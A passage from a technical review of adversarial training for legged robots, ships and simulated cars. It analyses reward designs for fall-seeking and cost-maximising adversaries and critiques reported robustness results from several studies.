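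The first term is the survival penalty. The second uses $g_z$, the vertical component of gravity as seen from the robot's body, which is −1 when the robot is upright, 0 when it lies on its side and 1 when it is upside down. The third rewards fast rolling and pitching, measured by the angular speeds $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$. For each joint whose torque $\tau_j$ exceeds its soft limit, the last term adds the excess as a fraction of that limit.

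The published weights for causing falls are 1 for survival, 0.1 for orientation, 0.05 for shaking and 5 for torque. The table applies them to a robot standing still and to a made-up case where it leans 30 degrees, rolls at 2 rad/s and has one knee 10% over its torque limit.

| Term | Standing quietly | Leaning, rolling and straining |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | −1 | −1 |
| Orientation | −0.1 | −0.09 |
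| Shaking | 0 | +0.2 |
| Excess torque | 0 | +0.5 |
| Total | −1.1 | −0.39 |

The adversary scores better in the second case even though the robot hasn't fallen, so it can learn from lean and torque long before its first success. Most of the guidance comes from the torque term, since leaning 30 degrees adds only about 0.01 and even turning the robot upside down would add only 0.2.

The torque term can also cancel the −1.1 per step that the adversary receives while the robot stands. Each unit of summed torque excess adds 5, so an excess of $1.1/5 = 0.22$ brings the reward to zero. This happens if one joint is 22% over its limit, or if all twelve are a little under 2% over. If the robot is also rolling at 2 rad/s, an excess of 0.18 is enough.

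Beyond that point, the adversary has the same problem as the reward-minimising one, because a fall would end its reward. If the excess stays at 0.30 and the body stays level and steady, the adversary receives 0.4 per step, for a discounted total of 40 if the robot never falls and 15.8 if it falls at step 50. Shi and colleagues' adversary did topple the robot with these terms in place, so the excess presumably stayed lower or didn't last. The same weights could still give a different result on a robot with weaker motors.

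One safeguard is to cap the combined shaping terms just below the survival penalty. The adversary's net reward is then negative for every step the robot survives, so a fall is always better for the adversary than letting the episode continue. However, once the shaping terms reach the cap, the adversary gets the same reward for bad states and very bad ones.

### Changing the weights changes the failure

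Each training run tends to settle on one kind of attack. To find others, Shi and colleagues changed the weights and let the adversary alter the commands and the robot's estimate of its own orientation.

| Weight | Falling over | Self-collision | Torque over limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orientation | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaking | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess torque | 5 | 0 | 20 |

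With the weights in the second column, the robot's base hit one of its front legs. With those in the third, a knee motor exceeded its limit when the robot landed on one foot.

In the torque column, a summed excess of only 0.05 cancels the survival penalty. The adversary can then do better by keeping the robot up and overloading its motors. This would be a flaw in a reward for falls, but here the engineers want the adversary to find overloads.

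The self-collision column has no shaping terms, so the adversary learned from the survival penalty alone, which, as shown above, carries no more information than a bare failure signal. Shaping therefore isn't always necessary. Sparse signals are a problem only where exploration rarely reaches a failure, and awkward commands may cause leg strikes fairly often. Shi and colleagues didn't report a run without shaping terms for falls.

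### A reward for toppling humanoids

Zhang and colleagues built a similar reward for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints:

$$R^{adv} = c_1\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{fall}} + c_2\,(\theta_r^2+\theta_p^2) + c_3\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_4\, v_z^2.$$

Here $\theta_r$ and $\theta_p$ are the body's roll and pitch, and $v_z$ is its vertical speed. This reward gives a bonus for a fall, whereas the ANYmal reward penalizes survival. It also adds a term for vertical speed and leaves out torque.

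With positive weights, none of these terms can be negative, so the adversary always gets some reward while the robot wobbles. Causing a fall is worthwhile only if the bonus $c_1$ is larger than the reward the adversary would get from further wobbling. Zhang and colleagues set the adversary's discount factor to 1, so later rewards count in full. If wobbling gives a reward of 0.1 per step and 950 steps remain, the bonus has to exceed 95. Their adversary also receives a penalty for each step at which it attacks, which makes prolonged wobbling less attractive if the adversary has to keep attacking to sustain it.

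The adversary's mixed objective, described earlier, is to maximise the difference

$$V^{adv}(s) - V^{m}(s),$$

where $V^{adv}$ is the adversary's expected future reward from state $s$ and $V^{m}$ is the controller's. A separate neural network estimates each value. At every update, the algorithm favors disturbances that turned out better than expected for the adversary and worse than expected for the controller. *Keep on Going* presents this as a way to target safety failures while also harming the controller's performance.

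The adversary's value and the controller's value come from different reward functions, so their relative sizes decide which one dominates the difference between them. Suppose one attack topples a robot that had been walking well. The adversary's value is 50, and the controller has earned 1.5 a step for 50 steps, which comes to about 59 at a discount factor of 0.99. A second attack makes the robot walk badly without falling. The adversary's value is then only 10, but the controller earns just 0.1 a step, which comes to 10 in total. Subtracting the controller's value from the adversary's gives −9 for the first attack and 0 for the second. An adversary that maximised its own reward would therefore choose the fall, while one that maximised the difference would choose the bad walking. Doubling the adversary's reward would change the differences to 41 and 10 and reverse the second adversary's choice.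 An engineer who uses this objective should therefore check how large each value is under attack, and whether the robot actually falls.

### A crash penalty inside the task reward

Another route is to put the failure into the task reward and leave the zero-sum game alone. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated car on an oval track. While the car is moving normally, its reward is

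$$0.025\, v\left(\cos\alpha - |\sin\alpha| - \frac{2p}{w}\right),$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\alpha$ its angle to the road, $p$ its distance from the centre line and $w$ the width of the road. If the car is stuck or damaged, it receives −2.5 instead. The adversary receives the negative of all this and takes full control of the car for one step after every ten of the driver's.

A crash now earns the adversary more than most other things it could do in one step, but the adversary is still rewarded for ordinary bad driving. Slowing a well-placed car by 40 units of speed reduces the driver's reward by 1 per step, so three steps at the lower speed reduce it more than one step of crash penalty does.

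Pan and colleagues also trained ten neural networks, each on a different sample of the same experience, to estimate the value of every action. The driver avoids actions for which the ten estimates differ, and the adversary seeks them out. The disagreement is meant to signal risk, but it does so indirectly, because the estimates can differ when a situation is merely unfamiliar and match when a crash is certain.

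The table shows the average crash penalty per episode, where zero means no crashes. All four controllers use ten networks.

| Disturbances in training | Nobody attacks | Random actions | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random, with a risk-averse driver | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary, with risk terms for both | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

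Training against an adversary halved the crash penalty under attack, and adding the risk terms nearly removed it. A risk-averse driver trained with random disturbances did hardly better under attack than an ordinary one, so the improvement seems to need the adversary as well. But both adversaries minimised a reward that included the crash penalty, so the experiment can't show how much that penalty contributed. The figures are averages of the best results, which probably makes every result look better than it should.

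### Breaking a written rule

Some failures are hard to express as a single bad state. For example, a ship that must give way to another has to turn early enough and far enough, and a single snapshot of its position can't show whether it did. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. Its rule for crossing encounters is roughly that whenever two ships have been on a crossing collision course for 60 seconds, the one that must give way has to turn by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds, and the collision course must have ended within 150 seconds.

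The logic also gives a graded score, called robustness, which is positive if the ship follows the rule and negative if it breaks the rule. Each basic condition gets a signed number. "And" takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over a period, and "eventually" takes the largest. The final score works like a smallest safety margin for the whole manoeuvre.

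Müller and colleagues make angles, distances and speeds comparable by dividing each by the fastest rate at which it can change, which converts them all to seconds. Suppose a ship turns 15 degrees when it should turn 20. At the maximum turning rate of 0.015 radians per second, the missing 5 degrees would take 5.8 seconds, so this condition scores −5.8. If the collision course ended with 12 seconds to spare, the "and" still returns −5.8. A ship that doesn't turn at all scores about −23, and one that turns 21 degrees scores 1.2, which means the search is close to finding a violation.

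A ship can't break a conditional rule about encounters if it never meets another ship, so its score may be high simply because no encounter occurred. Müller and colleagues therefore split the score in two. The search first tries to cause an encounter, with a large penalty until it succeeds, and only then tries to make the ship break the rule.

Their adversary is a standard optimisation algorithm rather than a learned policy. It tries up to 320 manoeuvres for the other ship, which must itself obey the rules, and the controller then trains on the resulting scenarios. The team compared this with training on random encounters, using ten random seeds for each method and three optimisation algorithms.

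On random test encounters where the rule applied, compliance rose from 78% to about 90%. On encounters from the adversarial search, it rose from 36% to 72–73%, but those encounters came from the same pools the adversarially trained controllers had practised on. The share of ships that reached their goal in the random tests fell from 75% to 44–47%. None of the controllers trained against a reward-minimising adversary, so the gain may come from having any adversary, not from its objective.

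### Failures nobody listed

The maritime rules in this study cover only the ship that must give way. The other ship must hold its course and speed, but no term in the search rewards making the controller break this rule. A controller could become excellent at giving way and remain unreliable when it should hold its course, and neither its training nor its compliance score would reveal this.

Training a controller against an adversary can make a harm more common if the adversary's objective omits it. A humanoid can often avoid a fall by bracing hard on one leg. If the adversary is rewarded for falls and tilting but not for torque, the controller may learn to brace whenever it is pushed. Suppose falls drop from 10% of episodes to 2% while overloaded knees rise from 5% to 30%. Counting only falls would show a fivefold improvement, even though the robot now damages itself more often. A small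 torque penalty in the controller's reward may not prevent this if the penalty for falling is much larger.

If every bad outcome counts as a failure, the adversary may learn to cause only the mild ones. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) notes that failures for a self-driving car could be collisions or near misses. If both count equally, the adversary can succeed by causing near misses and may never learn to cause a collision. Ending the episode at the first failure makes this worse, because a light touch of a robot's knee would end the episode before the heavy fall that was about to follow.

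The right list of failures also depends on the task. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains robots to fall safely and get up again, so it ends an episode when a joint or the body moves too fast, but not when the robot hits the ground. An adversary rewarded for ground contact wouldn't find real failures in that task. For most walking robots, a practical approach is to train a separate adversary for each listed failure, as Shi and colleagues did, and to record impacts, torques and contacts during every attack, including those the adversary isn't rewarded for causing.

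## Does training against fall-seeking adversaries make legged robots harder to topple?

Experiments so far suggest that it does. A four-legged robot and a humanoid both became harder to topple after training against adversaries rewarded for making them fall, and the humanoid also coped better with real stairs and slopes. But the researchers compared these robots mainly with ones trained under random disturbances, so the improvement may come from training against a learned adversary, whatever its objective.

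### Attacks on a competition-winning controller

The robot with the simple ANYmal controller did not fall in 1,000 trials of random pushes, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If each trial lasted 20 seconds, that rate would mean a fall about every two hours. If Shi and colleagues split the trials evenly among their four kinds of push, the failure rate for any one kind could be as high as 1.2%.

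Manual testing also missed the weakness most of the time, with only three of the 100 volunteers toppling the robot. To match the volunteers, who saw only a screen, the adversary in that comparison had the same controls and no access to the joint sensors. However, it had learned from a long run of simulated attempts, while each volunteer had five minutes. The result is therefore better evidence about quick manual testing than about what a practised human could do.

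Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger controller that some of them had helped build for rough ground. The controller takes 208 terrain heights around the robot as input, and its network has a memory of recent steps. The winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, had used it on a mission.

The adversary could change the commands and falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation. The team left out external forces because they couldn't reproduce precisely timed pushes on a real robot. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground both in simulation and on hardware, though the team stopped the hardware test before the robot hit the floor. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both.

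The true threshold may be lower. Shi and colleagues produced the 2-degree attack by scaling down the orientation errors of a stronger attack, so an adversary trained from the start with a 2-degree limit might have found another way to topple the robot. They also don't report how many times they ran the hardware test.

Errors of 3 degrees are realistic, and estimation errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. But such errors would rarely cause this fall by accident, because they would have to come at the wrong moments and coincide with the wrong commands.

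To keep the errors realistic, Shi and colleagues also had to stop the adversary from switching abruptly between its extreme values, which real estimation errors seldom do. They subtracted a penalty from the adversary's objective:

$$\lambda\prod_i \|\theta_i\|_\infty,$$

where $\theta_i$ holds the weights of the network's $i$-th layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The product is an upper bound on how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so keeping it small makes the attack smoother.

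Adversaries needed at least two channels to succeed against this controller. Shi and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each combination of channels, all under the same limits.

| What the adversary controls | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|
| Commands only | no |
| Orientation errors only | no |
| Forces on the feet only | no |
| Any two of these | yes |
| All three | yes |

An engineer who tested commands, sensors and pushes one at a time would have passed this controller. Attacks on stairs suggest why combined attacks work. When an adversary could also read the terrain, it first turned the robot towards the edge of a step, then used the step to make it fall. On flat ground, it skipped the turn and attacked directly.

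Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. An adversary with the same limits and reward also toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller quadruped. The A1 used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the robot's next movements with a physics model. Hand-designed controllers may therefore need the same kind of testing.

### Hardening the controller

To harden the competition controller, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary with all three channels, then resumed training the controller from its last saved version. The simulated robots faced the adversary with 5% probability and the usual random disturbances otherwise. The researchers kept the share small because the adversary topples the robot so easily that more exposure could make the controller overcautious. The controller learned to resist the attacks with its original reward, without any new penalty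 for falling.

The team then attacked the hardened controller again with newly trained adversaries. None made it fall, in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. An operator also pushed the robot during the hardware test.

This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the controller has no weaknesses left, since an attack may fail only because the adversary's training got stuck. Shi and colleagues don't report how many adversaries they trained for the re-attack. They consider the 208 terrain heights a likely weak point, but none of their adversaries could falsify those heights.

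The real robot also did better in tests without a learned adversary. When the team disturbed it on a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, it quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered better with the hardened one. Outdoors, the robot used the hardened controller to cross rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain roads. These were demonstrations with no success counts, so they don't show how large the improvement was.

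In a separate simulation, Shi and colleagues measured robustness as the smallest force limit at which an adversary could still make the robot fall. They compared three controllers: one trained without random forces, one trained with random forces of up to 100 N, and the second controller after hardening. They trained an adversary against each controller, let the adversary observe its current force limit, and then lowered the limit until the robot could withstand the attack.

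The controller trained without random forces was the easiest to topple, and the hardened controller was the most resistant, including on difficult, uneven terrain.

This measure can overstate a controller's robustness but not understate it. If one adversary needs a force limit of 60 N to topple the robot, for example, a better one might need only 40 N. The ranking therefore depends on the three adversaries having been about equally good.

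The hardened controller had also trained for longer than the one it started from. Shi and colleagues don't report a control run with the same amount of extra training under random forces alone, so part of the gain could come from training longer.

### Pushes to the left, then to the right

Each adversary tends to converge on one way of toppling the robot, so a single round of training against an adversary can leave other weaknesses unfixed. Shi and colleagues showed this twice with simple controllers.

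In the first demonstration, the adversary could push towards only one side of the robot. After the controller was hardened against these pushes, a second adversary was trained with the ability to push towards either side. It toppled the hardened robot, mostly by pushing towards the side that the first adversary couldn't use.

In the second, the random forces in the controller's original training came only from within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind, so the controller was not trained on sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After one round of hardening, the robot withstood larger pushes to the left but was still weak against pushes to the right, which a second adversary exploited. After the second round, it resisted pushes in both directions better.

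Shi and colleagues measured these changes with constant pushes, so the results don't depend on how well another adversary trained. The results show that hardening can fix a weakness but leave its mirror image almost unchanged. An engineer should therefore repeat the attack after every round, preferably with several adversaries trained from different starting points or with different rewards.

A symmetry term in training may help with mirror-image weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues add one to their humanoid's training:

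$$\|\pi(s)-M_a\,\pi(M_s s)\|^2.$$

Here $M_s$ swaps left and right in the state $s$, and $M_a$ does the same for the action. The term is zero when the controller responds to a push from the right with the mirror image of its response to a push from the left. Practice on one side should then carry over to the other. The term was added to produce more natural movement, and its effect on the number of hardening rounds wasn't tested. It also can't help with weaknesses that have no mirror image.

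### A humanoid under selective attack

For the Unitree G1, Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary and the controller in turn. The adversary could falsify the robot's readings of its own body, distort its map of the terrain, change the joint targets, and alter the stiffness, damping and torque of the joints. At each step it also chose whether to attack, and received a penalty if it did.

*Keep on Going*, the conference version of the study, gives success rates in simulation for three kinds of training. The figures combine results for walking over terrain and for copying recorded whole-body movements.

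| Disturbance during the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with domain randomisation | Trained against the selective adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Selective adversary | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

Domain randomisation helped against random disturbances but not against the adversary. The random disturbances and the adversary used the same channels and limits, so the adversary's advantage came from which errors it chose and when it applied them. In one example, it did nothing while the robot was on flat ground and attacked only a few times as the robot approached some stairs, which made the robot fall.

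The 95.7% may overstate how well the hardened controller would do against a new adversary. *Keep on Going* doesn't describe training a new adversary against the finished controller, so the test may have used attacks the controller had already trained against. In the ANYmal experiments, a controller hardened against one adversary could still fail against the next. The zeros are easier to interpret because they show that successful attacks exist within the perturbation range.

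The study also compared this selective adversary with one that attacked at every step. As the researchers raised the perturbation limits from one to four times their original size, controllers trained against constant attacks lost more reward than those trained against selective ones. This suggests that concentrating attacks on moments when the robot is vulnerable helps. But the comparison measures reward, and because both adversaries had the same objective of making the robot fall, it doesn't test whether seeking falls works better than seeking low reward.

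Training also suffered when the adversary attacked too rarely. For whole-body movements, the controller's performance improved as the adversary's penalty per attack rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then worsened as the penalty rose to 10, where attacks were so rare that the controller got little useful practice.

### Real slopes, stairs and sand

The tests on the real G1 had no adversary. The robot had to cross five kinds of terrain, using either a controller trained by domain randomisation or the hardened one. The preprint reports 20 attempts per terrain for each controller, while the conference version describes five groups of ten.

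| Terrain | Randomised, conference version | Hardened, conference version | Randomised, preprint | Hardened, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sand | 73% | 90% | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grass | 82% | 95% | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| All terrains | 65.4% | 90.4% | 64 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

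*Keep on Going* reports a 40% relative improvement in the success rate. The average success rate rose from 65.4% to 90.4%, a gain of 25 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms. In the preprint, successes rose from 64 to 90, or 41%. The failure rate fell by about 72% in both versions, which may be the more useful number for someone who has to deal with the robot's falls.

The conference figures are more recent, but they don't quite fit the description of the test, because 50 attempts per terrain can only give even percentages and several of the success rates, such as 47% and 71%, are odd. The preprint's counts are easier to check. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its 26-point gain runs from about 15 to 37 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. On grass alone, the difference between 19 and 16 successes could easily be chance.

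This calculation treats the two controllers as fixed. Training is partly random, so a second run of the same method could produce a better or worse controller. Running more trials with the first controller would not reveal that variation.

The controller trained by domain randomisation often tripped on thin ridges where two terrains met, because the robot's terrain map missed them. The hardened controller usually coped. The adversary had distorted that same map during training, so the hardened controller had probably learned to recover from unexpected steps. Domain randomisation also distorted the map, but didn't time the errors to do the most harm.

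On a 120-second dance, the randomised controller lost its balance after 65 seconds and the hardened one finished. The preprint instead describes a 48-second dance in which the randomised controller failed after 26 seconds. Neither version gives a success rate over repeated attempts, so the dance is weaker evidence than the terrain tests.

### Other recent legged robots

In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to TopA, a two-legged robot 70 cm tall and weighing 20 kg. Their adversary altered the speed commands and the perceived direction of gravity, and applied forces to the feet. After 1,000 iterations of ordinary training, they trained the adversary for 200 iterations and then the controller for 200, and repeated this cycle five times.

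In simulation, the researchers pushed the robot's torso with constant forces of up to 30 N in various directions and recorded how long it stayed up, with a limit of 10 seconds. The average rose from 8.48 seconds without adversarial training to 9.71 seconds with it. The reported improvement is 14%, but the time limit makes the gain look small. The average time lost to falls dropped by 81%, from 1.52 seconds to 0.29.

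The difference was larger with random noise added to the speed commands. At the highest noise level, the success rate over 100 runs was 12% without adversarial training and 73% with it. At the next level down, the rates were 34% and 85%. At the lowest level, both controllers nearly always succeeded. But the controller without adversarial training fell in a separate test at the same forward speed with no added noise, so its results may depend heavily on details of the simulation.

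The five cycles also doubled the controller's training from 1,000 iterations to 2,000, and Maslennikov and colleagues don't say whether the other controller received the extra 1,000. On the real robot, both controllers completed a course of about 100 metres, so that test doesn't show a difference in falls. Maslennikov and colleagues describe their adversarial training as similar to that of Shi and colleagues but don't state the adversary's reward, so it's unclear whether the adversary was trained to cause falls.

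An engineer can also protect a robot under attack without retraining its controller. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adds a safety filter, a separate program that adjusts the controller's actions when they would lead to failure. In simulations of a Unitree Go2 quadruped, failure meant that any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Under a learned disturbance, the robot stayed safe in 16% of trials without the filter and in all 50 trials with it, though 50 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. A useful filter must also let the robot make progress, which a simpler filter that hands control to a fallback policy mostly prevented.

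### No reward-minimising baseline

None of the hardening experiments includes a controller trained against a reward-minimising adversary. The results therefore support training against fall-seeking adversaries over training with random disturbances, but they don't show that a reward-minimising adversary would have produced a weaker controller.

There are reasons to expect either result. The reward-minimising adversary that Shi and colleagues tested never toppled ANYmal, so a controller trained against it might not encounter the pushes that cause falls. But an adversary that topples the robot in 1.4 seconds gives the controller only about 70 training steps per episode, compared with 1,000 from one that keeps the robot staggering for 20 seconds. Some of what the controller learns while the robot staggers may also help it prevent falls.

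Adversaries with other objectives have also produced robust quadrupeds. In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long and colleagues (2024) trained a controller against an adversary that learned to apply external forces. They constrained the ratio of the robot's loss in performance to the strength of the force, so a stronger push may disrupt the robot more, but only in proportion to its strength. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots, including a quadruped walking on its hind legs. Their tests differed from those used on ANYmal and the G1, so we can't use the results to rank the two approaches.

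## What if unsafe behaviour earns the robot more reward?

When ANYmal falls, it stops earning reward, so falling lowers the total for a robot that was walking well. Breaking a safety limit can instead raise the reward. A delivery robot that exceeds its speed limit covers more ground, and one that cuts across a forbidden zone arrives sooner. A reward-minimising adversary would make such a robot safer by slowing it down or keeping it off the short cut.

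### Two tasks in which breaking the limit pays

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run task, the robot earns reward for progress towards a distant target. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a corridor and another 1 for every step above a speed limit.

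In the Circle task, the robot's reward is its speed around a circle divided by (1 + its distance from the circle), so staying one unit inside the line halves the reward. But the safe zone is narrower than the circle, so a robot that follows the whole line leaves the zone on both sides. Crossing a limit doesn't end the episode in either task, so the robot keeps earning reward while it is unsafe.

### Why the best safe controller is at the limit

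Liu and colleagues call a controller feasible if its expected total cost is at most a threshold $\kappa$. The optimal controller is the feasible one with the highest expected reward. A tempting controller has a higher expected reward than the optimal one.

Every tempting controller is unsafe, because it earns more reward than the best feasible controller, and no feasible controller can do that. This follows from the definitions alone, so we can't infer from it how unsafe a tempting controller is.

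If a tempting controller exists, the optimal controller must also use up its whole cost allowance. Suppose the threshold is 5 and someone claims that a controller with a reward of 500 and a cost of 2 is optimal. A tempting controller earns 620 at a cost of 50. Before each episode, we could toss a biased coin and use the tempting controller with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa - 2}{50 - 2} = \frac{3}{48} = \frac{1}{16}.$$

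This mixture has an expected cost of exactly 5 and an expected reward of 507.5, so the original controller wasn't optimal. The same argument works for any controller whose cost is below the threshold.

The proof assumes that a controller can remember the coin toss for a whole episode, but an ordinary controller reacts only to the current state. Liu and colleagues argue that most environments don't require this added memory. The threshold applies to the average cost, so the mixture above counts as feasible even though its cost is 50 in one episode out of 16.

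Without attack, the controllers in the experiments averaged from 0 to 4.6 violations per episode, below the threshold of 5. But the number of violations doesn't show how close a robot comes to breaking a limit. A car that always drives at 99% of the speed limit has no violations, but a small sensor error could push it over the limit.

### Two ways to attack

Both of Liu and colleagues' adversaries falsify the robot's observations, and neither may change any reading by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. One maximises cost:

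$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right].$$

Here $B(s)$ contains every false observation within the limit, and $Q_c$ is a neural network, called a critic, that predicts the total future cost of taking action $a$ in the true state $s$. The adversary looks for the false observation $\tilde{s}$ that makes the controller choose the action with the highest predicted cost. At every step, it improves its false observation by following the gradient through the controller and the critic rather than by learning a policy, which takes less than 10 milliseconds.

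The other adversary replaces $Q_c$ with a critic for reward, so it tries to maximise the robot's reward, as training does. If the attack raises an optimal controller's reward, the controller under attack has become a tempting one, and every tempting controller violates the constraint. An operator who monitors only task performance would not notice the violation.

The argument holds only if the perturbation range is large enough for the attack to raise the reward and the controller is optimal. If the controller is more cautious, the attack may only improve its performance. For example, one of the hardened cars described below earned about 9% more reward in the Run task under the reward-maximising attack, with almost no violations.

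### Costs under attack

Liu and colleagues attacked controllers trained without an adversary, using five random seeds and 50 episodes for each. The table gives the average cost per episode.

| Task | No attack | Minimise reward | Change actions most | Maximise cost | Maximise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
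| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 0.03 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | not tested | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | not tested | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

An episode of Car-Run lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means the car was speeding almost all the time if it stayed in its corridor. Its reward rose by only 11% under both attacks, from 561 to 625, which suggests that the car had already been driving close to the speed limit.

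The fourth column shows a standard attack that changes the controller's actions as much as possible. It usually lowers reward, but in most of these tasks it raised cost much less than the other attacks. In Car-Circle, it cut the reward from 447 to 181 but raised the average cost to only 4.9, while random sensor errors of the same size raised the average cost to 29.6. A video on the project page for *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* shows the car performing badly under this attack but staying inside the safe zone.

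This attack is an imperfect stand-in for a reward-minimising adversary because it doesn't target reward, and in Drone-Run it raised the reward slightly. It also caused many violations in both drone tasks, and in Drone-Circle it did more harm than either of the new attacks.

The third column gives the results of a direct test, in which the adversary minimised reward within the same perturbation range and against the same controllers. It lowered reward by between 11% and 64%, but the cost never rose above its level without attack, and the robots were slightly safer. In Shi and colleagues' test, the reward-minimising adversary also failed to make ANYmal fall.

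Whether lowering a robot's reward makes it less safe depends on the task. In Run and Circle, a robot that does less is usually safer, so an adversary that lowers its reward moves it away from danger. If the easiest way to lower a drone's reward were to crash it, the same adversary might look very dangerous.

### Costs after adversarial training

To make controllers more robust, Liu and colleagues trained new ones on episodes in which an adversary falsified every observation, and they widened the perturbation range as training went on. They then computed new attacks against each trained controller. Each table cell gives the cost under the cost-maximising attack, then under the reward-maximising one.

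| Task | Random errors in training | Cost-maximising adversary in training | Reward-maximising adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 183.8 / 183.9 | 0.0 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 0.04 / 33.3 | 3.0 / 13.5 | 3.6 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 54.5 / 81.0 | 2.2 / 5.3 | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 70.9 / 95.2 | 1.4 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 12.9 / 23.3 | 0.9 / 11.2 | 6.8 / 2.4 |
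| Ant-Circle | 35.7 / 54.5 | 1.9 / 9.0 | 5.7 / 3.0 |

Training with random errors helped little in most tasks, but training against either adversary greatly reduced the cost. The hardened controllers also earned less reward when they were not under attack.

None of the controllers was trained against the reward-minimising adversary. The closest comparison comes from another defence, which leaves the training episodes unaltered but penalises the controller whenever a false observation would change its actions. Liu and colleagues tried this penalty with false observations from the action-changing attack and from the cost-maximising attack. The cost-maximising version never learned the Ant-Circle task. In the other five tasks, it had a lower cost than the action-changing version in nine of ten tests. In Ant-Run, for example, its cost under the cost-maximising attack was 34.3, compared with 70.5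 for the action-changing version.

This favours training against an adversary that seeks violations, but not conclusively. Both test attacks were designed to cause violations, which gives the cost-maximising version an advantage. Even without an attack, that version earned much less reward in some tasks, and a robot that does less tends to break fewer limits.

### A guarantee that needs the worst possible adversary

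Liu and colleagues point out that training against the cost-maximising adversary comes with a guarantee. If the finished controller's cost stays below the threshold under this attack, it stays below the threshold under every attack in the same range, because no other attack in that range can produce a higher cost.

They also prove that this maximum can be reached. A fixed controller is part of the adversary's environment, so choosing false observations is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Such a problem has an optimal solution without randomness, so an adversary gains nothing by randomising.

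The guarantee for the reward-maximising adversary is weaker. If the controller stays within the threshold under that attack, no attack in the range can make it earn more reward than the best safe controller. This doesn't rule out violations, because a controller can be unsafe and still earn little reward.

In practice, the adversary has to search for the maximum, and it often failed to find it. Against the undefended Ant-Run controllers, the reward-maximising attack caused almost twice as much cost as the attack meant to maximise cost. In Drone-Circle, the reward-maximising attack lowered the reward from 707 to 122, although it could have kept all 707 by leaving the observations unchanged.

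The results for the hardened controllers undermine the guarantee. Controllers trained against the cost-maximising adversary stayed below the threshold of 5 in all six tasks when that adversary attacked them again, but exceeded it in five tasks under the reward-maximising attack. In Drone-Circle, the cost was 0.9 under the attack that was supposed to maximise it and 11.2 under the other. The theory discounts later costs, unlike the experiment, but this can't explain the gap, because with a discount factor of 0.995 and 300 steps, 11.2 would still amount to at least 2.5, which is well above 0.9.

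The shortfall probably has several causes. The critics are only estimates, and gradient search can stop at a false observation that is better than its neighbors but not the best available. The formula also uses a critic for the controller without an attack, so the adversary chooses each false observation as if all later ones would be true, and may miss attacks that take many steps to set up.

Another of Liu and colleagues' results avoids this problem, because it bounds the cost without reference to a particular adversary. If a controller is feasible when nobody attacks it, no attack in the range can push its cost above $\kappa$ by more than

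$$\frac{2\,C_m L\epsilon\,\bigl(1-\gamma+4\gamma L\epsilon\bigr)\bigl(\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,p\bigr)}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Here $L$ limits how much the controller's action probabilities can change per unit of change in the observation, $C_m$ is the highest cost of one step, and $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. The bound correctly implies that smoother controllers and smaller errors are safer, but it is very loose. With $L=1$, $C_m=1$ and the car's settings, it is more than 160,000, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 200.

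### Errors that build up gradually

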